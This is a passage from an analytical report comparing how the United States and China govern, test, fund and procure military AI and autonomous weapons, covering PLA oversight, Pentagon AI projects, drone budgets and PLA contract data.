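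China is more open about its rules for arms exports, but these do not limit how the PLA uses its own weapons. Companies need approval from the State Council and the Central Military Commission to sell military items abroad, and buyers of armed drones must provide certificates stating who will use them and for what.

### Party control and the human role

Xi Jinping leads both the Communist Party and the Central Military Commission. Party committees and political commissars share authority with commanders throughout the PLA. The Lieber Institute notes that Party committees also shape the priorities of the state-owned companies that make most Chinese weapons. The leadership can therefore stop a military AI project without a public rule, a court case or a vote.

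Party control guards against disobedience better than against technical error. A drone used as ordered can still mistake a bus for a troop carrier. Party control could also either restrict or encourage autonomy. Leaders who insist on obedience have reason to distrust machines that act alone, but they may turn to such machines if they doubt their officers. The PLA has long complained of "five incapables", meaning that some officers struggle to judge situations, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, suggests that the PLA may use advanced AI to make up for such weaknesses.

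Wang and colleagues found no PLA article specifically about making the PLA's own AI "politically reliable", although civilian rules penalise AI output that defames the PLA. They suggest that the PLA may assume its systems meet political requirements, but say researchers still need to test this explanation.

PLA writers have discussed how much control people should keep. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022) summarised two articles from *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper. Both are opinion pieces that do not bind commanders. In one, a naval researcher argued that people would remain integral to uncrewed operations, from developing the technology to planning and carrying out missions. The other described "human-in-the-loop" control as a step towards "human-on-the-loop" control, in which a person supervises and can intervene.

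China has made some public commitments on human control. Chinese diplomats tell the United Nations that autonomous weapons must remain under meaningful human control, and in November 2024 Xi and Biden affirmed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment specifies how the PLA should approve a particular system.

In March 2026, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group demonstrated a drone swarm called Atlas. According to the Lieber Institute, one operator directed up to 96 drones, which the company claimed could distinguish targets, divide tasks and strike by themselves. Directive 3000.09 would determine whether an American equivalent needed a senior review, but no known public Chinese document explains who would have to approve Atlas for use or what evidence they would need.

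### Testing rules and their gaps

The PLA has general rules on testing equipment. The Central Military Commission brought new regulations into force in February 2022, and its public summary describes performance tests, followed by operational tests and then assessments in service. American practice is broadly similar, since both militaries test a weapon's technical performance and its usefulness in realistic conditions. The summary does not specify how much evidence an autonomous weapon needs or what happens after a software update, both of which Directive 3000.09 addresses.

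Chinese defence experts have described serious problems with testing AI. In the articles Bresnick read, some point out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet in war. Others complain that tests are expensive, can be dangerous, and lack common standards. Several want manufacturers to test each part before connecting it to others. For example, a drone would have to work alone before being tested in a swarm, because swarms can fail in ways that a single drone cannot.

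These complaints date from 2020 to 2022, so the new regulations may have addressed some of them. The complaints still show that Chinese experts saw testing as a practical condition for using AI in war. A commander who cannot tell when a system will fail has good reason not to rely on it, even if no rule forbids its use.

### What PLA authors worry about

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI, published from 2020 to 2022, and closely analysed the 59 that discussed obstacles to its development and use. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of those, defence industry researchers wrote 16, and academics at non-PLA universities wrote 12. People with other or unknown affiliations wrote the remaining 11.

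The authors expected AI to speed up decisions and improve targeting, and many saw a chance to overtake the United States. But they doubted that current systems could be trusted. They worried that officers could not understand why a model recommended an attack, that small changes to its input could fool it, and that people might lose control of it. Some warned that such failures could kill civilians, hit friendly forces or start a war. At least one explicitly urged caution in applying military AI.

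The PLA also has little combat data for training its models, because China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and its exercises may not resemble real battle closely enough. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data existed only on paper. A lack of suitable data can slow a programme as much as regulation can, but only until the military gets better data.

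Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. Many discussed using AI to speed up the "kill chain". Writers also worried about scarce data, hidden backdoors and hallucinations, which are false outputs presented as fact. Some feared that officers would overlook AI errors because a human would never make them. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued that AI cannot take responsibility for its actions, so its users need clear lines of accountability. Researchers at the PLA's Army Research Institute developed a framework for rating how vulnerable the PLA's AI systems are.

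Studies disagree about how much Chinese authors worry about escalation. Most of the authors Bresnick cites thought new technologies could undermine strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear powers have little reason to strike first. An earlier CSET study also found many Chinese experts concerned about unintended escalation. Wang and colleagues, however, found little discussion of escalation or uncontrolled AI. Yuan (2026) describes a Chinese debate about the risks of bringing AI into nuclear forces.

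The choice of texts probably explains much of the disagreement. Bresnick searched for articles that paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", so the sample was likely to include authors who write about escalation. Wang and colleagues drew heavily on technical journals, where engineers discuss radar, drones and algorithms. So neither study measures how common a worry is across the PLA. Opinion may also have changed between the two periods, but their sources differ too much to tell.

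Some PLA warnings about military AI are aimed at the United States. Shi Haiming, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, and two co-authors warned that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. A PLA social media account condemned Google for loosening its limits on military AI in 2025. Such statements are weak evidence of restraint at home, because the PLA can criticise a rival's weapons without limiting its own.

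### Faster buying and tighter supervision

China has opened military contracts to more companies while supervising those contracts more strictly. In 2018 its defence-industry regulators more than halved the list of weapons and parts that companies need a special licence to develop or make. The Central Military Commission's rules on ordering equipment, in force since November 2021, call for competition between suppliers and closer supervision of contracts. These changes come closest to deregulation in the American sense because they removed an obstacle for private firms, but they cover who may supply the PLA and do not address what its weapons may do.

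Some of the defence experts in Bresnick's study wanted closer ties with business, arguing that commercial data companies could process military data more cheaply and improve its quality for training. This is an argument for military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and procurement.

The tightening has come mainly from anti-corruption campaigns. The PLA's procurement website publishes notices that ban suppliers from bidding because of misconduct such as rigging bids or submitting false documents. In July 2023, the department that buys the PLA's weapons asked the public to report corruption dating back to October 2017. Li Shangfu, who had led the department for most of that period, lost his post as defence minister three months later, and the Party expelled him in 2024. In January 2026, the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang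 Youxia, the PLA's most senior general and an earlier head of the same department.

These purges can delay weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute reported that the revenue of China's largest arms companies fell by 10 per cent in 2024, and linked the fall to contracts that officials had postponed or cancelled amid corruption allegations. The figure covers all weapons, so it does not show whether AI projects slowed. A purge may bring in honest officials who reject faulty equipment that their predecessors accepted for a bribe, but it may also frighten officials into approving whatever the leadership wants, so it does not amount to a safety check.

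### What outsiders can infer from silence

Outsiders can see a good deal of what the PLA wants to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. These requests show the PLA's priorities, but not whether a system passed its tests, who approved it, or what limits its operators must observe. Outsiders also cannot see secret directives, classified journals, or cases where an official halted a project because it was unsafe.

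China has not published a rule requiring human control of its weapons, but this is only weak evidence that the PLA has no strict internal rule. The PLA treats its plans for new technology as secret, so its internal rules on weapons would probably not become public. Publishing a strict rule would earn China some diplomatic credit, but it would also show rivals how Chinese weapons behave, which is reason enough to keep the rule secret.

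The same caution applies to the Lieber Institute article's judgement that China often puts military priorities ahead of legal safeguards. The article plausibly argues that the drive for rapid modernisation rewards speed, but much of its evidence is the lack of public documents on design and legal review. If the reviews were thorough but secret, those documents would still be missing. The article also acknowledges that centralised control could, in theory, impose uniform legal standards on the whole industry.

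Wang and colleagues found little writing on escalation and uncontrolled AI, and they offer three possible explanations: PLA researchers may not care about these dangers, may discuss them only in restricted journals, or may leave them to civilian experts. They could not determine which is right. They also relied on abstracts or summaries where full articles were unavailable, so they may have missed some discussion.

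Bresnick notes that Chinese authors can damage their careers by openly criticising the PLA, so published criticism is more informative than silence. But researchers may stress gaps that their own laboratories could fill, and many authors have no access to the most advanced systems. Their articles are good evidence that Chinese experts recognise the dangers of unreliable AI, but much weaker evidence that commanders act on those concerns.

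### American and Chinese rules compared

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules? | The president, the Pentagon and Congress | Mainly the Central Military Commission, under Party leadership |
| Are they public? | The main texts are, but some annexes and the results of weapons reviews are not | Laws and some summaries are; no detailed rules on autonomous weapons are known |
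| Who can waive them? | The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases; the Barrier Removal Board can waive other internal rules | Unknown, though the Central Military Commission can presumably change its own rules |
| Who can object? | Congress, military lawyers and testers, suppliers, courts in some cases, and the public | Officials and researchers can raise concerns internally or in cautious articles; no independent body is known to have the power to block a system |

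## What does the United States government pay for and push for in AI?

The president sets the goals of the American national AI agenda, and officials turn them into plans, projects and budget requests. Congress then decides how much to fund. A president can order an agency to start work but cannot appropriate money, so several of the agenda's best-known documents provide no funding. The orders and most budget requests are public, but the Pentagon publishes much less about what it has bought, and parts of its spending are classified.

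### From a presidential goal to a national plan

On 23 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The order provides no money, but it gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. It also required them to identify agency actions taken under Biden's repealed AI order that might obstruct the new policy, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them.

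The White House released the resulting AI Action Plan in July 2025. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists the plan's three pillars as faster innovation, AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. About 19 of the plan's recommendations name the Pentagon, according to Breaking Defense, which notes that they are not orders. DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025) describes one of them, a "virtual proving ground" for AI and autonomous systems at the Pentagon. The plan also calls for investment in making AI systems easier to interpret, control and protect from attack.

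Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, and these do bind federal agencies. They cover ideological bias in the AI that the government buys, faster permits for data centres, and exports of American AI.

The Genesis Mission is a federal program to use AI in science. In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order of 24 November, Trump told the Department of Energy to build a shared computing platform. The platform is meant to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing and the government's scientific datasets. Researchers would use it to train models on scientific data and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems for the platform, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. It had 270 days, until late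 August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them.

The Department of Energy (2025) said the mission would double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the order contains no budget and assigns only the cost of its own publication, which the Department of Energy must pay. Under the order, the demonstration, fellowships and prize competitions depend on money from Congress.

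Genesis is a civilian programme with military uses. The order says the programme should strengthen national security, and the Pentagon promised in its January 2026 strategy to support the platform and use its computing power.

### The seven pace-setting projects

Defense Secretary Hegseth built that strategy around seven "pace-setting projects". Each has a single leader, who must show progress to senior officials every month. The first demonstrations to military users were due within six months, by 9 July 2026. The strategy gives few technical details, so the last column of the table is partly inferred from each project's stated purpose.

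| Project | Stated purpose | Technical work it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out ways of fighting with and against AI | Groups of drones that coordinate with little human direction |
| Agent Network | AI agents help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike | Agents that handle long tasks and changing data |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulation, to stay ahead of enemies that use AI | Simulations realistic enough for developing and rehearsing tactics |
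| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons within hours | Tools that speed up analysis and design |
| Project Grant | Deterrence through "dynamic pressure with interpretable results" | Unclear |
| GenAI.mil | Three million military and civilian staff get leading commercial models | Models that run on networks at every level of classification |
| Enterprise Agents | Agents take over parts of office work | Secure links between agents and administrative systems |

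Agent Network's task is battle management, which means tracking forces and deciding what each should do. An agent doing this must combine reports that arrive at different times and may conflict, revise its plan, and pass instructions to other software. Its mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's single bad answer because they can carry into every later step. The Pentagon therefore needs agents that are reliable over long tasks, and records that let an officer see where a recommendation came from.

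An enemy can jam a drone swarm's communications, so each drone needs enough computing power on board to keep working when it loses contact. The swarm also needs a way to reassign tasks when it loses drones. The Pentagon's spending plans include "multi-domain collaborative autonomy", in which air, sea and land drones communicate and carry out missions with minimal human involvement.

GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, depends less on new research. Secret networks are separate from the public internet, so a company cannot connect them to its ordinary service. The company must run the model in an approved facility and repeat the installation and security checks for each update, which makes the strategy's 30-day target for new models hard to meet.

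The Department of War also tells programme managers to buy AI systems in modules, with interfaces documented well enough for another company to connect its product without the original contractor's help. The department could then replace one supplier's model with a better one. This gives suppliers a reason to build components that work with their rivals' products.

The strategy also creates demand inside the armed forces. Every service, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three projects to follow the seven. Future funding for AI projects is to depend mainly on how much people use them and how much they affect missions. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI or autonomy face a budget review. These rules could expose tools that nobody wants, but they also encourage commanders to add AI to an exercise to protect its budget.

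Hegseth gave no funding amounts for the projects. According to the strategy, the money will come from existing AI budgets, a reserve of withheld funds, and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the July 2025 tax and spending law.

### How the government uses private capital

The United States relies on private companies for its military's frontier models rather than building its own. In June and July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop prototypes, including AI agents, for national security tasks. Each agreement is worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon could pay far less than the combined maximum of $800 million, and even that is small compared with the "hundreds of billions" of dollars that, according to the January strategy, private investors are putting into American AI.

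The government supports that private investment by making data centres easier to build. Executive Order 14318, which Trump signed on the day the Action Plan came out, speeds up federal permits for large data centres and the power equipment they need. It also directs agencies to offer federal land, including suitable sites on military bases. According to the notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, the order revoked an earlier order on AI infrastructure that Biden had signed in January 2025, six days before leaving office. Biden's order had already offered federal sites to AI companies, with conditions on clean energy.

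The Pentagon also uses loans to attract private money. Its Office of Strategic Capital lends to manufacturers of critical technologies, a category much wider than AI. The July 2025 law gave the office's credit programme $1 billion to support up to $100 billion in loans and guaranteed loans. This is possible because the appropriation has to cover only the expected cost to the government, such as losses from defaults, while borrowers repay the rest.

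Company leaders also advise the military on what it needs. In September 2026 Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare and the technologies it will require. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the project's directors include Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Palmer Luckey of the weapons maker Anduril. They know the technology well, but their companies could profit by meeting the needs they identify.

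### What the Pentagon requested and what Congress granted

Congress provided the first large sum through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. The July 2025 law gave the Pentagon about $156 billion, available until September 2029. Most of the lines that name AI are in the U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20005* (2025):

- $250 million for the "artificial intelligence ecosystem", which the section does not define
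- $250 million for AI at Cyber Command
- $145 million for AI that enables one-way attack drones and naval systems
- $124 million for AI at the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test facilities

These four lines total $769 million. The same section provides $250 million for a digital test environment, where engineers can try a system in many simulated situations before risking a real one. The Pentagon is paying for better test tools while halving the staff of the office that independently checks the results.

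Hardware gets much more money. The section provides $1.4 billion to expand the industry that makes small drones. Defense One's *Pentagon’s spending plan doubles down on land, air, sea robots* (2026) describes a Pentagon spending plan, obtained by the outlet, that adds $2.1 billion for medium-sized drone boats, $1.5 billion for small ones and $1.3 billion for underwater drones. Some of this money will pay for software, so the lines labelled "AI" understate what the Pentagon spends on AI. Large parts of the plan are classified.

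For fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. Congress funds individual programmes rather than autonomy as a whole, so the final act contains no single figure to compare with the request. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* reports that the Pentagon counted $113.3 billion from the July 2025 law as part of its 2026 request. Some of the $13.4 billion may therefore be money that Congress had already granted.

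Forecast International's *Analyzing the Final FY26 Defense Appropriations Bill* (2026) found that Congress made additions of its own, including $3.7 billion for early-stage research in AI, materials, sensors, hypersonic engines and other fields. Congress also added $381 million for the Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for military use.

For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which coordinates its drone programmes and had received $225.9 million the year before. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) described this as an increase of more than 24,000 per cent. That figure exaggerates the growth, because a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brought "all unmanned efforts" together, including training and maintenance.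 The request is roughly four times the $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 request, although the two categories do not match exactly.

Only $1 billion of the DAWG request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a future reconciliation law, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, defended this choice by saying that reconciliation money gives officials more freedom over when to spend it, which suits technology that changes quickly. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, arguing that companies need steady yearly budgets before they will invest in research and factories. Hurst's argument fits drone software, which may need changing within weeks, better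 than it fits a production line that takes years to pay for itself.

Congress has not passed the reconciliation law that the request relied on. In June 2026, two senior Republican senators doubted that it could pass. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, then said the Pentagon might give up some expensive traditional weapons to buy more drones (Freedberg, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, 2026). By 23 November, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations panel was saying that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026). The regular 2027 budget was also unsettled, almost two months into the fiscal year.

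The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill, *Defense, 2027*, gives the best indication of how much of DAWG's proposed funding may survive. It proposes an additional $3 billion for DAWG in the regular budget. If that comes on top of the $1 billion already requested there, DAWG would receive about 7 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted, which would still be many times its 2026 budget.

| Item | Requested | Granted by late November 2026 |
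|---|---|---|
| AI and digital testing in Section 20005 | Not known | $1.02 billion |
| Autonomous systems, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | No matching total |
| DAWG, fiscal 2026 | Not known | $225.9 million, plus $500 million under the plan for the July 2025 law |
| DAWG, fiscal 2027 | $54.6 billion | Undecided; the Senate committee proposed an extra $3 billion |
| All drones and counter-drone weapons, fiscal 2027 | More than $70 billion | Undecided; the Senate committee proposed $6.2 billion |
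| Office of Strategic Capital, fiscal 2027 | $20.2 billion | Undecided |

### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

Large budgets do not guarantee deliveries, as the Pentagon's best-known drone programme showed. In August 2023 the Biden administration announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months, mainly to counter China in the Pacific. The drones were to be "attritable", the Pentagon's term for cheap enough to lose in battle. The deadline passed in August 2025, and press reports put deliveries in the hundreds. The Pentagon kept many details secret, so outsiders cannot check that number against an official count.

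A commentary in Defense One (2026) says Replicator was "limping along" by 2025 because it had no permanent home in the Pentagon, lacked consistent funding, and faced criticism from Congress over slow progress. In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved Replicator into DAWG.

The reorganisation continued in July 2026, when Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems, as Williams reported in *Under new management* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* describes a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, which would sit below an existing command. On 30 September Hegseth went further and announced a full Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with powers like those of a military service. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command and aims for initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

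The command could correct the weakness that Defense One identified by giving drones a permanent organization, a senior advocate and dedicated careers. Hegseth also wants it to bring buyers, engineers and front-line troops together to change designs quickly, as Ukraine has done. But each new organization takes time to set up, and this one needs legislation. According to the internal memo that Vincent obtained, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. That might let the command start on time, but with weaker powers and no secure budget, much as Replicator did.

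The objection that more is announced than achieved applies beyond drones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that the Pentagon runs impressive AI trials but fails to expand them. It also argues that the military can adopt AI quickly and still use it responsibly. If it is right, looser rules alone will not get these trials expanded.

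Spending figures support part of this criticism. Almost a year after the July 2025 law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the money, a slower pace than for ordinary appropriations, according to the Senate committee. The Pentagon has until 2029 to commit the rest, so the delay does not prove that programmes are failing. A staff shortage may lengthen the delay. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, which explains that year's final budget, expresses concern that recent cuts to the Pentagon's purchasing workforce would slow the programmes that Hegseth wants to speed up.

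Despite some failures, the Pentagon had begun receiving small drones by June 2026 through Drone Dominance, a separate programme to buy them in bulk. But officials have disclosed little about DAWG's progress. Without regular figures on deliveries and performance, Congress and the public cannot easily tell whether DAWG is doing better than Replicator.

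## What does the Chinese state pay for and push for in AI?

China's leaders set AI goals in national plans that rarely include a budget. Ministries, local governments and state investors then provide the money, and no known public document gives their total spending. The military's share is even harder to trace.

### Three plans and their targets

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists the plan's targets for three dates.

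| Year | Technical goal | Size of the core AI industry | Size of related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

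The State Council acknowledged in the plan that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It proposed a large new research programme on AI theory and shared technologies, linked to existing state programmes in fields such as chips, robotics and brain science.

A short section on the military called for AI to support command decisions, war games and defence equipment. Universities, companies and arms makers were to set up regular channels for cooperation, so civilian researchers could take on defence projects and military technology could reach civilian markets.

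*From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set these targets. Much of the industry's growth since 2017 might have happened anyway, so it is weak evidence that the plan worked.

Premier Li Qiang introduced a second programme, AI Plus, in March 2024, according to *China's AI Ambitions and U.S. Competition* (2025) from the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank. The State Council (2025) published detailed instructions in August 2025 for six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. The "penetration rate" of AI agents and smart devices is supposed to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but the State Council does not specify whether this means a share of people, companies or equipment. China is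 supposed to have become an "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035.

The 2017 plan largely aimed to catch up in research and build an industry, whereas AI Plus mainly aims to get people and companies to use AI. Defence is not one of AI Plus's six fields, although its section on governance calls for more use of AI in "maintaining and shaping national security". Officials have since written more detailed plans for individual sectors. One for manufacturing, translated by CSET, calls for factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models.

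The military has a larger place in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers the whole economy from 2026 to 2030. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that China's legislature adopted the plan at the end of its session of 5 to 12 March 2026. In EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the military chapters promise to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces". They also promise ways to counter similar enemy forces, better use of military data and changes to procurement.

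The plan's civilian chapters call for research on AI agents, robots, "swarm intelligence" and possible routes to general AI, and for studies of whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Much of this work is dual-use, since software that coordinates warehouse robots may also help coordinate drones. The military chapters set no budget for AI and do not specify how much an "intelligent" force may do without human approval.

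### How a plan becomes money

The State Council addressed its AI Plus instructions to every provincial government and ministry. Local leaders' careers depend partly on how well they carry out Beijing's priorities, so many want AI companies, industrial parks and computing centres of their own. The 2017 plan encouraged this by calling for local trials and national AI parks. By 2021, according to AFPC, China had 15 AI pilot zones.

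This competition lets Beijing try many approaches at once, but it leads provinces to build the same things. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

Much of the public money reaches companies through government guidance funds. A government puts in part of the capital and invites state-owned companies, banks and private investors to add the rest. A manager then buys shares in promising companies. A 2021 CSET study by Ngor Luong, Zachary Arnold and Ben Murphy counted 1,741 guidance funds in early 2020. The funds aimed to raise 11 trillion yuan (about $1.55 trillion) but had raised only 4.76 trillion. These figures cover many industries, so they greatly overstate what was available for AI.

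Beijing has since added large national funds. The third phase of its chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan in registered capital. In January 2025 it helped create a 60 billion yuan AI fund. In March 2025 officials announced a National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, which they expected to attract about 1 trillion yuan for young technology companies over 20 years. The new five-year plan relies on this fund to expand venture capital.

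Companies can also get cheap loans and tax relief. AFPC reports that China's central bank planned a $70 billion programme to support bank lending to small and medium-sized technology companies. Under the five-year plan, companies will be able to deduct more of their research costs from taxable income, and government offices will buy more Chinese-developed products.

The state pays for research more directly through its laboratories. The 2017 plan assigned AI work to existing national laboratories. The new plan puts national laboratories at the centre of a wider network, gives scientists more freedom over how they spend grants, and promises a larger share of research spending for basic research. According to AFPC, China spent 5 per cent of its research and development budget on basic research in 2018, compared with 17.3 per cent in the United States.

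Some of this money is wasted, though nobody has published a reliable total. Funds that back risky technology should expect some companies to fail, so failures alone do not prove waste. Money that sits unused or merely pays a company to move from one province to another is better evidence. Luong and colleagues described Chinese complaints about funds that struggled to find suitable projects, and in January 2025 the State Council told local governments not to set up funds just to lure companies.

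Computing centres have had similar trouble. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing capacity was idle. Yet AFPC had reported two months earlier that many of the roughly 50 Chinese companies developing AI models were short of computing power. Both can be true if the new centres are too far from their customers or have chips unsuited to the models they want to run.

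Chinese planners have responded by trying to use existing capacity better. The five-year plan calls for a national system to monitor computing power and match it to demand, and for more leasing of computing power. It also directs officials to avoid "low-efficiency or ineffective investment", but this applies to all government investment and does not show how much AI spending has been wasted.

### How military-civil fusion works

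Military-civil fusion grew out of an older policy that mainly moved military industry into civilian production. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) explains that Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms companies in 1978 to make civilian goods, partly to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced the present strategy in 2007. Xi has expanded it, so that the PLA can draw on civilian technology and arms companies face more competition.

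Since 2017 a Party commission chaired by Xi has led the strategy. The Central Military Commission controls what the PLA buys, while civilian ministries and local governments support companies and universities that might become suppliers. The industry ministry also oversees the "Seven Sons of National Defence", universities that work closely with the PLA.

A private company that wants military work registers as a supplier. It also needs security clearance for classified projects and a special licence for the weapons and parts that remain on the restricted list. It can then bid for a contract the PLA has advertised. The first contract may be small, but McFaul and colleagues explain that completing it can lead to invitations to bid for unadvertised work, which may be more profitable than civilian work. Registered suppliers may also receive subsidies.

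Universities can bid too, and some first build ties with state-owned arms companies. Tsinghua University, one of China's leading centres of AI research, has cooperation agreements with two state-owned missile and space companies. It won seven AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones.

Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, shows how local investment and military demand can combine. Its founder had helped design fighter aircraft at a state-owned institute. The Fujian and Guangxi governments invested in the company, which later sold its TB-001 armed drone to the PLA Rocket Force. The PLA has flown the drone on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call the sale one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system.

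Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public. McFaul and colleagues say the reasons are unclear but the goals have not changed. The new five-year plan supports this. In translation, its military chapters do not use the phrase, but they promise to "improve the channel" through which the PLA adopts civilian technology. They also call for military and civilian standards to work together and for major infrastructure to meet defence needs.

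American pressure is a plausible reason for the change. In May 2020 Trump barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that supported the military-civil fusion strategy. In September 2024 a US House committee criticised the military ties of Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Shanghai Jiao Tong's president had publicly promoted its fusion work two years earlier. The University of California, Berkeley then ended its partnership with Tsinghua, and the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong. Publicising fusion now risked losing access to American universities, though no Chinese official is known to have given this as the reason for the change.

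### What the PLA buys, and from whom

McFaul and colleagues examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The 2,090 notices that included a price totalled $535.5 million, a tiny fraction of China's military spending. The number of notices rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, and their value rose by 12.5 per cent.

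In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The study looked closely at the 338 that won two or more and sorted them by whether they reported state ownership. It uses the term "nontraditional vendors" for companies that reported none.

| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Known value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | Not given as a total | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
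| Nontraditional vendors | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors made up more than 70 per cent of these 338 suppliers and won the most contracts, but state-owned enterprises received more than twice as much money. China Electronics Technology Group, the state-owned company behind the Atlas drone swarm, won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned enterprise. The leading nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including one for speech processing and translation. A vendor's ownership can be hard to establish. The AI company iFlytek sold its stake in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but iFlytek executives were among the new owners.

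Some contracts went to universities without well-known military ties. East China Normal University, which an Australian think tank had rated as low-risk, won five, including one for software that helps uncrewed vehicles understand their surroundings. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract to analyse uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a method in which AI learns by trial and error. McFaul and colleagues think this work would help assess how robust such systems are. The PLA therefore seems to be paying for research on reliability as well as new capabilities.

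Probasco and colleagues drew on more than 9,000 of the PLA's AI-related requests for bids from the same two years, concentrating on command, intelligence and targeting. The PLA asked for software to predict political tensions from news and social media, and for better ways to find American ships and submarines. It also wanted tools to create and detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. One request described a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away.

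Most of these projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, suggesting that the PLA was paying for experiments and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons. A Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2025) found a November 2024 request for AI-powered robot dogs and described Chinese interest in drone swarms that track targets on their own.

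Earlier studies suggest that the PLA was already interested in autonomy by 2020. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* identified 343 AI-related contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records. AFPC cites a CSET analysis of 119 contracts that the army, navy and air force awarded between April and November 2020. About 38 per cent were for intelligent and autonomous vehicles, and about 17 per cent were for intelligence and surveillance. The samples differ too much to show how PLA spending has changed since then.

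All these studies rely on records that the PLA chose to publish. The PLA may keep its largest or most advanced AI projects secret, so the low value of the public contracts does not show that it spends little on AI.

### Open-weight models and American chips

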